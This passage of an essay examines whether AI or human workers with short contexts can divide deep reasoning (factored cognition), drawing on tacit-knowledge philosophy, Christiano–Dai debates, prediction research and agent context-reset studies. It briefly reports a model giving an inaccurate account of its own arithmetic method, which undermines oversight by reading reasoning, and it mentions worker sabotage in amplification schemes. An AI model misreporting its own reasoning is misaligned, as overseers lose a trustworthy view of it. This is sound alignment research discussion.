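Shared goals don't help Byrnes's laser engineer, who already wanted only a working device. They don't shorten the month that Brooks's new programmers need for training, and de Prony's computers would still have needed to be told how many digits to carry. Enough free labour might help with some of these problems, for instance by trying thousands of ways to divide a task, if somebody can recognise a good division without doing the whole job first. It helps least with conveying what is wanted. Wentworth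 says that in software a manager can explain the entire problem in detail, without dividing it, and the engineers will still quite often build the wrong thing. Some of what she wants is lost when she puts it into words, and only she can notice what is missing.

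## The objection from tacit knowledge and intuition

Workers can pass each other only what they put in writing, and people can do many things they can't explain in writing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called the knowledge behind such abilities tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, you can recognise a friend's face among a million others but usually can't say how.

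Tacit knowledge is a problem for the hypothesis if the group needs a skill that none of the workers starts with and nobody can teach in writing, or if the workers have the skill but it works only on something too large for one of them to see. It isn't a problem in every case. If the workers are copies of one person, for example, they all recognise the same faces and none of them has to explain how.

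### Rules and skills

Polanyi's best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, and riding the curve keeps her up. If she leans at an angle θ while moving at speed v, the curve that balances her has radius

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half the speed it's about 7. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it wouldn't help them, because nobody can work out a tangent while falling over.

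But a rule that is useless to the rider can still be useful to someone else. Engineers have built riderless bicycles that use equations like this one to steer and stay upright. A tree of workers can take as long as it needs to work out the tangent, so the example doesn't settle whether a written method could replace the rider's own.

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, argued that written rules are never enough on their own. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacks the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. People can consult rules stupidly, by picking the wrong one or by applying the right one at the wrong moment. If they needed a further rule to avoid that, they would need another to apply the further rule, and they would never get round to acting. So at some point a person has to know how to do something without consulting anything. (Jason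 Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in a 2001 paper, *Knowing How*, that people often apply what they know without any separate act of consulting it, so the regress never starts.)

A worker in a tree could run into the same regress if she doesn't see how her instructions apply to her case, asks a sub-question, and gets back more instructions. The regress ends as soon as some worker sees what to do without further instructions, and Ought's H brings the ordinary know-how of a computer science graduate to every session. Ryle's argument is therefore a problem for a rulebook but not for a tree of people, though it leaves open how much know-how each person needs.

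Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, thought that experts need a great deal of tacit knowledge. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe a learner driver who changes gear at a fixed speed because her instructor told her to. Later she begins to listen to the engine, and after years of driving she changes gear without thinking. In their view, she has stopped using the rules rather than learned to follow them faster, and she responds to each situation because it resembles many others she has been in. The brothers also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

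If the Dreyfus brothers are right, a worker who asks an expert for instructions gets the rules the expert used as a beginner, and a group that follows them will perform like beginners. Kaplan's games are decent evidence that he could play well without much conscious analysis, but they aren't evidence about whether enough analysis could have beaten him. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. However, chess is an easy case for search because the rules determine who has won.

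### Lasers that didn't work

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied experts' attempts to pass on skills in writing. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed scientists at British laboratories who had tried to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody had succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with somebody who had a working laser. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins adds that nobody succeeded by learning from a go-between who hadn't built one.

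One difficulty was that the lead from a capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, which nobody realised at first. Some scientists made it short anyway, because they were copying the layout of a laser they had seen. Someone working from a circuit diagram, which doesn't show how long a wire should be, could easily make the lead too long and end up with a device that looked right but didn't work.

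This seems to count against a tree of short-lived workers. The readers in Collins's study were trained physicists who had months, and they still couldn't do it from written accounts. Also, in a chain of workers who each pass on written notes, almost every worker is a go-between.

But once somebody knows that the wire matters, "keep this lead short" is easy to write down. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: knowledge that people happen not to have told each other, knowledge that depends on having a human body, such as how to balance on a bicycle, and knowledge that people pick up only by living in a society, such as how to cycle in a particular city's traffic. He thinks only the third kind will resist explanation for the foreseeable future. A tree that could run experiments might discover the problem with the wire by comparing working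 and non-working lasers. It would probably have more trouble acquiring a lawyer's sense of what a judge will find reasonable.

### Thinking with hidden steps

Rafael Harth makes the objection much broader. He thinks intuition is the same mode of thought as any other, though people tend to treat it as special and often cite Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who produced formulas without being able to explain how he found them. When you read 5 × 8, "forty" just comes to you, and you have no more access to how your brain produced it than Ramanujan had to the source of his formulas. The same is true of picturing a hammer or running to where a ball will land. Harth suggests that people call a result intuition when they can't explain it afterwards, and that they don't call 5 × 8 intuition because anyone can explain why the answer is 40.

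He calls these single steps primitives. A programmer's primitives probably include 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Most other people have to start from 2 and double it nine times, and doubling 512 may take them several smaller steps. A professional chess player has primitives for judging how promising a position is. Conscious reasoning can combine primitives but can't break one down, and neither can a worker who writes sub-questions.

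The group has to manage with the primitives its members already have or acquire new ones, which people mostly do through talent and long experience. Mastering a field is popularly said to take 10,000 hours, though Harth doubts this is literally true. That would be 40,000 of Ought's 15-minute sessions, and each worker gets one. A tree of experts would start with the experts' primitives but couldn't add many more. Harth concludes that a tree can't acquire a large class of skills that one person could learn by thinking for long enough.

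He is surely right about what a single worker can learn. But, as Christiano argued about calculus, a group may be able to get the same result from smaller steps. This is harder to imagine for Ramanujan's formulas, which Harth thinks most people couldn't have found even with a month for each problem.

Researchers can look inside a language model and compare how it does a task with how it explains what it did. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate sum, while another worked out the last digit from 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Claude had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but developed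 its own way of doing it during training.

This should worry anyone who wants to supervise reasoning by reading it, because a plausible account of the steps may be false. It matters less to the question of whether the work can be divided. The school method also gives 95, and a worker who can only add single digits and carry can follow it without knowing anything about the model's method. Arithmetic is an easy case, though, because people found an explicit method long ago and can prove that it works.

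### Knowledge that waits for a cue

Steven Byrnes is more worried about when people use what they know. He pictures a person's understanding as a vast number of small, mostly inactive routines, each of which runs when a certain kind of situation comes up. His example is the belief that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. This is often false, but a programmer can get by with it because she has other routines that respond to the exceptions. One responds to file paths, for example, and another to code for menus and buttons.

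Byrnes compares this to a team meeting where you sit quietly until someone suggests an idea that you tried last week, and then immediately tell everyone it didn't work. In factored cognition, you present your report and leave the room, so nobody hears anything important you would have said later. This made Byrnes "cautiously pessimistic", although he agreed with Harth that the problem might be solvable.

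Part of the answer is that the next worker is a copy of you. If years of programming taught you about file paths, the copy knows about them too and will react on seeing one. The group loses only what you learned during your session, such as the fact that the idea failed. You could write that down, but someone would have to read the note at the right moment. The tree could assign workers just to compare each new suggestion with every old note, which is tedious but divides very well into short tasks.

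The problem is harder when a cue is split between two workers, as the facts were between Wentworth's business owner and her lawyer. Suppose one worker knows that a program has to run on both Windows and Mac, and another is looking at a line that opens the file `data\results.csv`. Both know that the backslash works on Windows but not on a Mac, yet neither has any reason to mention it. Giving every worker all the information would solve the problem, but their contexts would no longer be small.

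### Skills that need the whole input

Wei Dai's objection is about how skills are stored. Suppose you speak English and French. Your ability to translate is stored in the strengths of the connections in your brain, and you may only be able to use it by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind. Five workers as fluent as you can't use much of that ability if each gets three words of the sentence, because none of them learned to translate from such fragments.

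In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai extends the argument to working out what a request means and what would help the person who made it. People do this when they can see the whole request and its background. Workers who see only fragments would take requests too literally and often wouldn't notice that a sentence was ambiguous.

In 2016, Christiano described an extreme mathematical case in which a person's brain contains a random function f, which assigns either 0 or 1 to every possible string of bits. The person hears a string at one bit per second and replies with the value of f. A worker limited to 15 minutes can hear at most 900 bits, so no number of workers can find the answer for a 901-bit string, because f is random and its values on shorter strings carry no information about this one. Christiano thought this wouldn't matter if f were just noise, but that if f encoded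 how to make accurate predictions, a group without it might lose out to a competitor that had it.

Real skills have more structure than random functions. For example, the meaning of a sentence depends a good deal on the meanings of its phrases, so the pieces carry information about the whole, and the group loses only what they leave out. The size of the pieces matters too. Ought's H can read several pages in 15 minutes, so if she is bilingual she can translate a paragraph without dividing it.

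Dai was replying to Christiano's proposal, in *Universality and security amplification*, to use much smaller pieces, so that no worker ever reads a message complex enough to persuade her to commit sabotage. The translation example is a strong objection to contexts that small. To object to 15-minute contexts, Dai would need examples of skills that require taking in much more at once, such as an editor's sense that a character in chapter 30 no longer sounds like the person in chapter 2. Christiano's comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* describe another possible example, a scientist whose skill works only on full inputs.

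### Learning the skill again

Christiano accepts the translation example, which he credits to Dai, and proposes to divide such tasks anyway. The group would translate a sentence without any one translator seeing the whole sentence, and the translation would get worse. After enough rounds of amplification, the system might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano thinks this could be acceptable if the group is still good at learning from the outside world, including from human experts. It could then learn French again from data and store that knowledge outside any one worker's head.

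Dai asked to see this done on a real sentence, about undisciplined children in a class, some of whom "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's procedure considers every way to cut the sentence in two. Workers list plausible meanings for each half, and others judge what the whole could mean given each pair of meanings, and how plausible that is. Each half then goes through the same procedure. The sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places for the first cut and about 1.8 billion ways to divide it all the way down to single words. But it contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, so a tree that stores its answers doesn't have to repeat much work.

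The meanings are harder to handle than the number of cuts. Dai chose the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. It could mean that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, or that the undisciplined children in general tended not to be able to sit still. Christiano's sketch finds the first meaning, but he wasn't sure it could find the second without searching a very large database for similar phrases, or deliberately checking nearby meanings that the writer might have confused with the literal one.

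Dai also asked what the tree adds if its workers contribute only literal-minded steps, since you could just train a neural network on pairs of sentences, as the best machine translators of 2018 did. Dai could see no way for a tree to match those translators unless its workers simulated the network, each acting as a "human neuron". Christiano answered that the workers could use a different method that translates even better.

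But his method seems to depend on the workers knowing a lot of linguistics. If linguists have all missed some concept, every worker lacks it, and having them check each other doesn't help. A neural network can learn to translate without anyone having named the concept. When it gets a sentence wrong, training adjusts the weights that contributed to the error. Dai didn't see a way to find which of a tree's many sub-questions had gone wrong.

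Christiano's answer was to add each mistake to a store of past experience that the system would consult when making later decisions. He also conceded that some trial and error is unavoidable. If someone hands you a black box containing a random circuit of 20 logic gates, at some point you can only guess and check. And he agreed that acquiring a skill may first require abilities that are harder for a machine to learn than the skill itself. For example, linguistics may be harder to learn than translation.

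A tree could therefore plausibly relearn French if it has enough data. But relearning is a much weaker defence of the substantive hypothesis, in which workers understand the steps they take. If the tree stores its French in a file of millions of numbers tuned by trial and error, the skill is as tacit as it was in a person's head.

Some skills also have to be learned from very little data. Alex Zhu gives the example of an extremely awkward friend who brings clever replies on slips of paper to his dates and reads from them when he doesn't know what to say. Telling him to stop is easy, but it's harder to explain the mistake in a way that also prevents similar ones, and there is no large dataset of such situations. Christiano agreed that examples like this may show how much implicit knowledge people have, but he didn't think an AI has to represent things the way people do to be safe. He may be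 right about safety, but the factored cognition hypothesis is about competence.

### When dividing a judgement improves it

All of these objections assume that undivided judgement is good, an assumption psychologists have tested. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts' overall impressions and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training or whether a prisoner would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

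In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues examined 136 studies comparing human judgment with mechanical prediction. Mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while the human judges did so in 6 to 16 percent. The mechanical advantage held regardless of the judges' experience, and the judges did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

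A formula can even beat the expert it imitates. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he fitted a weighted sum,

judgement ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a test score and each w is the weight that the clinician seemed to give it. For most of the clinicians, the sum was slightly more accurate than the person, probably because it weighed the scores the same way every time. If these clinicians had some subtler skill that the sum left out, it helped them less than their inconsistency hurt them.

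As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman divided the judgement of recruits into parts. He told interviewers to stop forming general impressions and to score six traits separately, he recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). One interviewer complained that he was turning them into robots. The combined scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had. But Kahneman also had the interviewers close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give one overall score, which predicted performance as well as the six trait scores combined. This fits factored cognition fairly well, since the person at the top of a tree also makes an overall judgement after seeing separate answers.

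But in most of this research, someone who knew the field had already decided which scores to collect. Robyn Dawes, who did much to develop Meehl's line of research, thought people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it. Meehl also saw that a formula can miss something obvious. It may correctly give a man a high chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will ignore the prediction. The broken leg is the kind of cue Byrnes has in mind, and a worker who sees only the scores won't know about it.

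Kahneman later worked with Gary Klein, a psychologist with a much higher opinion of experts' intuition, to find out when people should trust it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that the situation must offer reliable cues and that the expert must have had a good chance to learn them, with quick and clear feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters usually meet these conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events don't.

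A group loses little by dividing the work where feedback is poor, because experts' intuition isn't worth much there. Where feedback is good, intuition is more valuable, but the group can also relearn the skill from that feedback if someone has recorded it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a newborn in intensive care was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but who couldn't at first explain how they knew. Researchers went through particular cases with them and listed the cues. Some weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A new nurse could read that list in well under 15 minutes, though she would probably have to see quite a few babies before she could use it.

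## Whether deep understanding can be built by workers with short contexts

A new nurse can read a list of warning signs in a few minutes, but a research project produces much more to read. A worker who joins one for 15 minutes has to spend some of that time learning what earlier workers found. Whether such workers can build deep understanding depends largely on how long catching up takes and how fast that time grows.

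Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of progress, or 60,000 minutes, not counting the time people spend catching up. A worker who reads for c minutes has 15 − c minutes left to add something new, so the number of turns is

N = 60,000 / (15 − c)

| Minutes of catching up | Turns | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| 12 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 14 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| 15 | no number is enough | – |

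Christiano's usual answer to waste is to add more labour, and a tree of a million workers can easily supply 20,000 turns, though the turns must happen in order if each depends on the one before. But when turns last 15 minutes, more labour doesn't help at all, because every worker leaves just as she becomes useful. The formula also treats c as fixed, whereas in most projects there is more to read every week.

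### The alchemists' ceiling

The commenter who accepted Christiano's one-week scientists but doubted that ten-minute ones could replace them had in mind a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017). In it, an alchemist explains why his guild can't spare anyone to save a dying prince. He starts with an imaginary science in which learning something takes a tenth as long as discovering it, and nobody can discover anything new before learning everything already known. The first scholar does 70 years of research. The second learns it in 7 years and adds 63, for a total of 133. The third needs 13.3 years to catch up and has 56.7 left. (The story says 66.7, which is a slip.)

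Write K for the research done so far, L for the length of a working life, and r for how many times faster learning is than discovery. After each scholar,

new K = K + L − K/r

K stops growing when an alchemist needs a whole lifetime to learn the earlier work, which happens at K = rL, or 700 years. The hundredth alchemist has about a day left for research after catching up.

For one of Ought's workers, L is 15 minutes. If each worker learns ten times as fast as her predecessors discovered, the ceiling is 150 minutes of progress. The first 22 workers reach 90 percent of that ceiling, and the next million together add less than 15 minutes. To get past 1,000 hours of progress, each worker would have to learn more than 4,000 times as fast as her predecessors discovered. If each worker had an eight-hour day instead, she would have to learn more than 125 times as fast, and with a 40-hour week, more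 than 25 times.

Some discoveries can be summarized briefly. Johannes Kepler spent years working out the orbit of Mars, but his conclusion that it's an ellipse with the Sun at one focus takes only seconds to read. Reading it doesn't give you Kepler's understanding, but it may be all you need for the next step.

The man listening to the alchemist also reasonably objects that one architect can study walls while another studies windows. If each worker needs only a fraction q of what the group knows, the ceiling rises to rL/q. With q at 1 percent, the ceiling for Ought's workers rises from two and a half hours to 250. If the amount each worker needs stays the same as the total grows, and she can learn it with time to spare in her session, there is no ceiling. So the two sides mostly disagree about how much one person has to know to extend a growing body of knowledge.

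Patent records give some evidence that catching up with existing knowledge has become harder. Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that inventors have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. Among American inventors, the age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade and team size by about 17 percent per decade. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields. These trends could have other causes, such as changes in whom firms name on a patent.

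Jones also found that in fields with more earlier knowledge to build on, inventors specialised more and worked in bigger teams, but didn't start noticeably later. This favours the hypothesis, because it suggests that people deal with deeper knowledge largely by dividing it. But even a narrow specialist studies for years first, which Ought's workers can't do, and Jones thinks that narrower expertise leaves each inventor less capable on her own.

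### A ladder and a book nobody has read

One test Ought discussed was to give the hardest exercise in a textbook to people who hadn't read the book. In a mechanics textbook, the exercise might be about a uniform ladder 4 metres long, leaning against a wall with its top 3 metres up. The wall and floor are frictionless, so the ladder slides down from rest, and at some point its top comes away from the wall. How high is the top at that moment, and how fast is the ladder's midpoint moving sideways?

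At three minutes a page, a 400-page book takes 20 hours to read. One worker has time for only five pages, but she doesn't need to read the whole book. The top worker sees the problem and the table of contents, and asks when a sliding object loses contact with a surface. Another worker reads the section on contact forces and replies that a wall can push but not pull, so contact ends when the push falls to zero. A third adds that only the wall pushes the ladder sideways. The ladder's midpoint therefore gains sideways speed until contact ends, so the group has to find where that speed would peak.

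Further workers get the speed from energy, since whatever energy the ladder loses in height it gains in motion. If the top has come down from height h₀ to h, the sideways speed u of a ladder of length L satisfies

u² = (3g / 4L²) × h² (h₀ − h)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A worker who knows nothing about ladders can now try some heights. For h₀ = 3, the part that changes, h²(3 − h), is 3.375 at 1.5 metres, 4 at 2 metres and 3.125 at 2.5 metres. Calculus confirms that the peak is at exactly 2 metres, where u is 1.36 metres per second.

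Perhaps ten workers could do this after reading 15 or 20 pages between them. That is encouraging, but the example is easy because somebody spent years organising the book so that readers could find things. At the edge of a subject, no such book exists, so the workers would also have to write one.

### Four ways to reduce the reading

The most obvious way is to write summaries. Suppose the energy worker gets one line instead of the chapter, saying that the energy of motion is ½mv². This is true of a block sliding without turning, but the ladder turns as it falls, and turning takes energy. If she leaves out that energy, her formula has g instead of 3g/4, and the speed comes out as 1.57 metres per second, which is 15 percent too high. The height still comes out as exactly 2 metres, so anyone who checked only the height would think the method was right.

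Whoever wrote the summary may have had no reason to mention turning, because the detail mattered only for a later question. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in AI systems, which can silently lose some of the constraints they were working under when they condense their own history. Repeated rewriting makes this worse. If every turn loses a thousandth of the remaining detail, 6,000 turns leave about a quarter of 1 percent. The group can avoid this by keeping the originals and only adding to them, but then the notes keep growing. Ought considered letting workers edit a workspace instead, which keeps it short, but then each new worker sees only the latest version, not how it came about.

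New concepts can shorten the notes while losing less information. Every slice of the falling ladder moves at a different speed, and a worker could add up the energy of a hundred slices. She can avoid this by using the moment of inertia, a single number that describes how hard an object is to turn. For a uniform rod turning about its midpoint, it is mL²/12.

*Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) gives an economic model of how this helps a person who can combine only a few facts at once. In its example, Mr. Green has a $400,000 gain on an asset. He can sell it this year, when his other income is $100,000, or next year, when it will be $200,000. The ordinary tax is 30 percent of his other income plus 15 percent of the gain. The minimum tax is 25 percent of the amount by which his other income and the gain together exceed $100,000. Each year he pays whichever tax is larger.

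Over the two years, he will pay $160,000 if he sells now and $155,000 if he waits. Almost nobody can see this just by reading the rules, but it's easy to work out in steps. To find this year's minimum tax if he sells now, he adds the gain to his income to get $500,000, subtracts the exemption to get $400,000, and takes a quarter of that, which is $100,000. After each step he can forget the numbers that went into it. He also needs concepts such as "minimum-tax base" to know which numbers belong together.

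Mr. Green is a lot like a worker with pointers, since he can think about very little at once but has an unlimited store of earlier conclusions. The model is a good reason to doubt that a small working memory by itself rules out hard reasoning. But the model lets him draw freely on everything in the store, so it leaves out most of the effort of catching up on earlier work. He can also go wrong by stopping early. If he notices only that the ordinary tax takes 15 percent of the gain in either year, he may conclude that timing doesn't matter and lose $5,000.

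Concepts take time to learn, and they leave out the conditions under which they hold. For example, mL²/12 gives the wrong moment of inertia for a ladder with a painter standing on it. Somebody also has to invent the concepts. In Alexander's story, editors rewrite the books so that students learn twice as fast, which doubles the ceiling to 1,400 years, but an editor can only rewrite what she already understands. If someone needs 1,000 hours with a subject to see which concept would simplify it, no 15-minute worker will see it, although she could use the concept once she had it.

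Pointers avoid throwing anything away, because a worker can leave the chapter on rotation closed and open it when she needs it. A half-finished product can also serve as a note. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) reports that an AI agent did better at long computer tasks when its context relied more on the things it had made, which it could inspect, and less on an account of how it had made them. With Claude Opus 4.7, the success rate rose from 43.9 to 49.7 percent.

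With pointers, a worker misses whatever she doesn't think to open. She will open the chapter on rotation only if she suspects that rotation matters. Good labels help. When Anthropic had a team of AI agents write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for a computer to check, the system kept theorem statements in separate files from their proofs, with a plain-language description of each statement so that agents could find and reuse it. But searching gets harder as the store grows. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, cites tests in which reliability fell as irrelevant sessions piled up around the relevant ones, long before the store was full.

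Finally, a worker can ask whoever did the earlier work. In Ought's version, the worker has a pointer to an earlier worker's state after a particular message, and can ask that worker a new question. The energy worker could ask whether ½mv² applies to a rotating object. People can't return to an earlier state of mind, so in practice someone else answers from the old workspace, and whatever isn't written there is lost. A language model loses much less, because its makers can save and reload the text in its context. In both cases, the worker still has to know whom to ask and what to ask.

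### State that may not compress

All four methods assume that a worker can use existing knowledge one piece at a time. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the person who imagined a scientist digesting earlier work for a whole week gave a reason to doubt this. Many searches have what the commenter called "wide" state, meaning that the searcher keeps in mind where they are, where they have been, and what they thought of the other places they could have gone.

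The commenter gave the simplex algorithm as an example of a search without this problem. It is a standard method for questions such as which mix of products makes the most profit from limited labour and materials. The algorithm moves from one possible solution to a better one, and a single table of numbers contains everything needed for the next move. A worker can take the table, make one move and pass on the updated table. The commenter expected the creative problems that matter most to be different.

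Even if the table has a million entries, workers can easily pass it between them, because each new entry depends on at most four old ones and nobody has to take in the whole table. So a large state is wide, and hard to pass on, only if someone has to consider many separate items together.

Suppose a group has notes on 300 failed experiments. If the next good idea comes from comparing two of them, a large tree of workers can check all 44,850 pairs. If it takes three, there are about 4.5 million combinations. If it depends on a pattern across ten particular experiments, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, and most of the workers will see nothing interesting. A scientist who ran all 300 might notice the pattern. The group could also find it if some pairs suggested part of the pattern, because later workers could combine those parts, as Mr. Green does with his taxes. The group would be stuck if the pattern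 showed only when all ten were side by side and nobody had any idea which ten to pick.

Christiano replied that the group should spread the state over many workers, and agreed that whether this works is an open question. The thread ends with his request for an example from modern science of understanding that a long-lived person could use to answer questions but a large number of short-lived people couldn't.

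The request was fair but hard to meet in a comment, since anything you can describe in a paragraph has been compressed into a paragraph. Better evidence would be a handover that failed although the notes were good. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, described one in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). One group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the code, full documentation and advice from the first. Even so, it repeatedly proposed patches that would have ruined the design, when the existing structure already offered a simple solution. The original programmers saw this at once.

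Naur concluded that the programmers' understanding went beyond anything they could write down. But the documentation discussed the features that the newcomers failed to use, so the case is at least as good an example of how much work it takes to catch up. The original programmers could also explain a better proposal once they saw a bad one. A tree that could show them every proposal would have avoided the damage, but it would have needed people with long experience of the compiler.

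### Agents that keep only their notes

AI agents now work under conditions quite close to Ought's. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, and a long task eventually exceeds that limit. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) cleared the agent's context each time it was nearly full, after the agent had written a file for its successor. The new context pointed to that file. The tasks included repairing software, building websites and making a series of purchases for one customer.

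A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, succeeded on 45.3 percent of the tasks. After training to make choices more like those of a larger model, it succeeded on 64.6 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for the larger model. Most of the gain came from better notes. It largely disappeared when the training left out the words that the agent wrote into its files, but leaving out the same number of words at random still gave a score of 63.3 percent. Luo and colleagues also continued the same episodes with the agent's own notes, notes from another episode, or no notes. Agents did best with their own notes and worst with none.

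So writing for a successor is a skill that training can improve a lot. This is a point in Christiano's favour, since he expected people to need some training to divide their work well. But the experiment didn't include an agent that kept its whole context, so it doesn't show how much the interruptions reduced performance.

*Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that wipes its context with one whose context keeps growing. The first agent decides when to wipe, and keeps only a plan with its progress and a list of facts it has verified. On GAIA, a set of questions that require a lot of searching, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2 percent with the growing context and 65.0 percent with the wipes. The difference is only five questions out of 103, but the wipes at least did no harm. Old search results and failed attempts distract a model whose context keeps growing,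 so using one continuous thinker as the standard of comparison slightly overrates that thinker.

Yet these questions suit short contexts. Each has a short answer, and progress towards it consists mostly of facts such as a name or a date. The results give no evidence that an agent could pass on a half-formed theory as easily.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports figures similar to those in the last row of the table. On BrowseComp, another test of difficult web searches, agents summarised their past work whenever they ran out of room. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43 percent however much extra budget it had for doing so. With the same setup, extra budget raised the scores of newer models substantially, to 68 percent for Opus 4.5 and 84 percent for Opus 4.6. These models were also better at searching, so their summaries don't account for all of the improvement.

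The notes also changed between models. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, two of them nearly identical notes about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten files and had won three gym badges. One file listed lessons from its failures, including the exact position of a wall it had confirmed was solid.

Engineers don't always choose short contexts when they have an alternative, though. Anthropic used full context resets for long programming jobs because Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too early as its context filled. Each reset needed a handover file with enough detail for the next agent and made the work slower and more expensive. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran the agent as one session that condensed its history along the way.

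All these agents also start with far more than H does. Sonnet 4's context could hold about 150,000 words, which would take a person ten hours to read, and it had already learned most of what is in the textbooks, so it only had to catch up on the project. The results therefore support the case for Christiano's week-long scientists more than the case for Ought's 15-minute workers. They provide very little evidence about Yudkowsky's workers, who know only arithmetic when they start on Hessian-free optimisation.

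### What would settle it

A better test would need a subject that no worker could have studied. Experimenters could invent a simulated world with its own physical laws and let the workers learn about it only by running experiments. Some groups would work in turns of 15 minutes, others in turns of a day or a week, and all would have the same total time and write their own notes. Using language models as the workers would make this affordable, with limits on how much text each one could read and write instead of time limits.

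Every so often, the experimenters would give each group new problems about the world and measure how much a newcomer has to read before she adds anything that later workers keep. If that amount levels off well below a full turn, and the short-turn groups keep improving until they match the others, then workers with short contexts can build deep understanding. Someone who believes in wide state should expect the reading to grow until it fills the turn. Scores on the problems would then level off, however the groups rewrote their notes or divided the subject, at a level that rises with the length of a turn but not with the number of workers. To rule out human transistors, the experimenters could also change one of the world's laws without warning and see whether the workers who rely on it can tell which of their methods no longer apply.

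## What mathematics shows about dividing reasoning

Mathematicians have divided some very large pieces of reasoning, and they can check the result more strictly than anyone can check a contract or the design of a laser. But checking a proof, writing it out, finding it and understanding it are separate tasks, and a group that divides one doesn't always divide the others. In August 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. By Anthropic's account, Claude then volunteered to write a paper on it. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work to understand it, while Claude and another employee produced a version that a computer could check.

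The factored cognition hypothesis is mostly about finding answers, since a tree of workers has to come up with the answer itself, but most of the evidence from mathematics is about checking proofs and writing them out.

### A proof for four strangers

Infinitely many primes, including 3, 7, 11 and 19, leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The proof fits on four cards, which could go to four people who never meet.

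1. If some numbers each leave remainder 1, so does their product. For two of them, (4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1, and you can multiply in the others one at a time.
2. A number that leaves remainder 3 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3. The number is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves 1 or 3, and by card 1 they can't all leave 1.
3. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. The result, N, leaves remainder 3. No prime on the list divides N, because each of them divides N + 1.
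4. No finite list contains every prime that leaves remainder 3. By card 2, N has a prime factor of this kind, and by card 3 that factor isn't on the list.

The person with card 4 can rely on cards 2 and 3 without knowing why they are true. If the list is 3, 7 and 11, then N is 4 × 231 − 1 = 923, which is 13 × 71, and 71 is the new prime. Given only the four statements, the strangers could probably also have written the proofs.

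But somebody had to think of N, and adding 1 looks just as natural as subtracting it. Euclid added 1 in his proof that there are infinitely many primes. If you added 1 here, the person with card 3 could still show that no prime on the list divides the result, but the result would leave remainder 1, so card 2 wouldn't apply. With the list 3 and 7, for example, you get 85 = 5 × 17, and both factors leave remainder 1. To see why subtracting works, you have to think about cards 2 and 3 together.

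Someone who understands the proof can also tell where else it works. The same argument works for primes that leave remainder 5 when divided by 6. It fails for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves remainder 1 although neither factor does. Each stranger could certify a card without knowing any of this.

### The classification of finite simple groups

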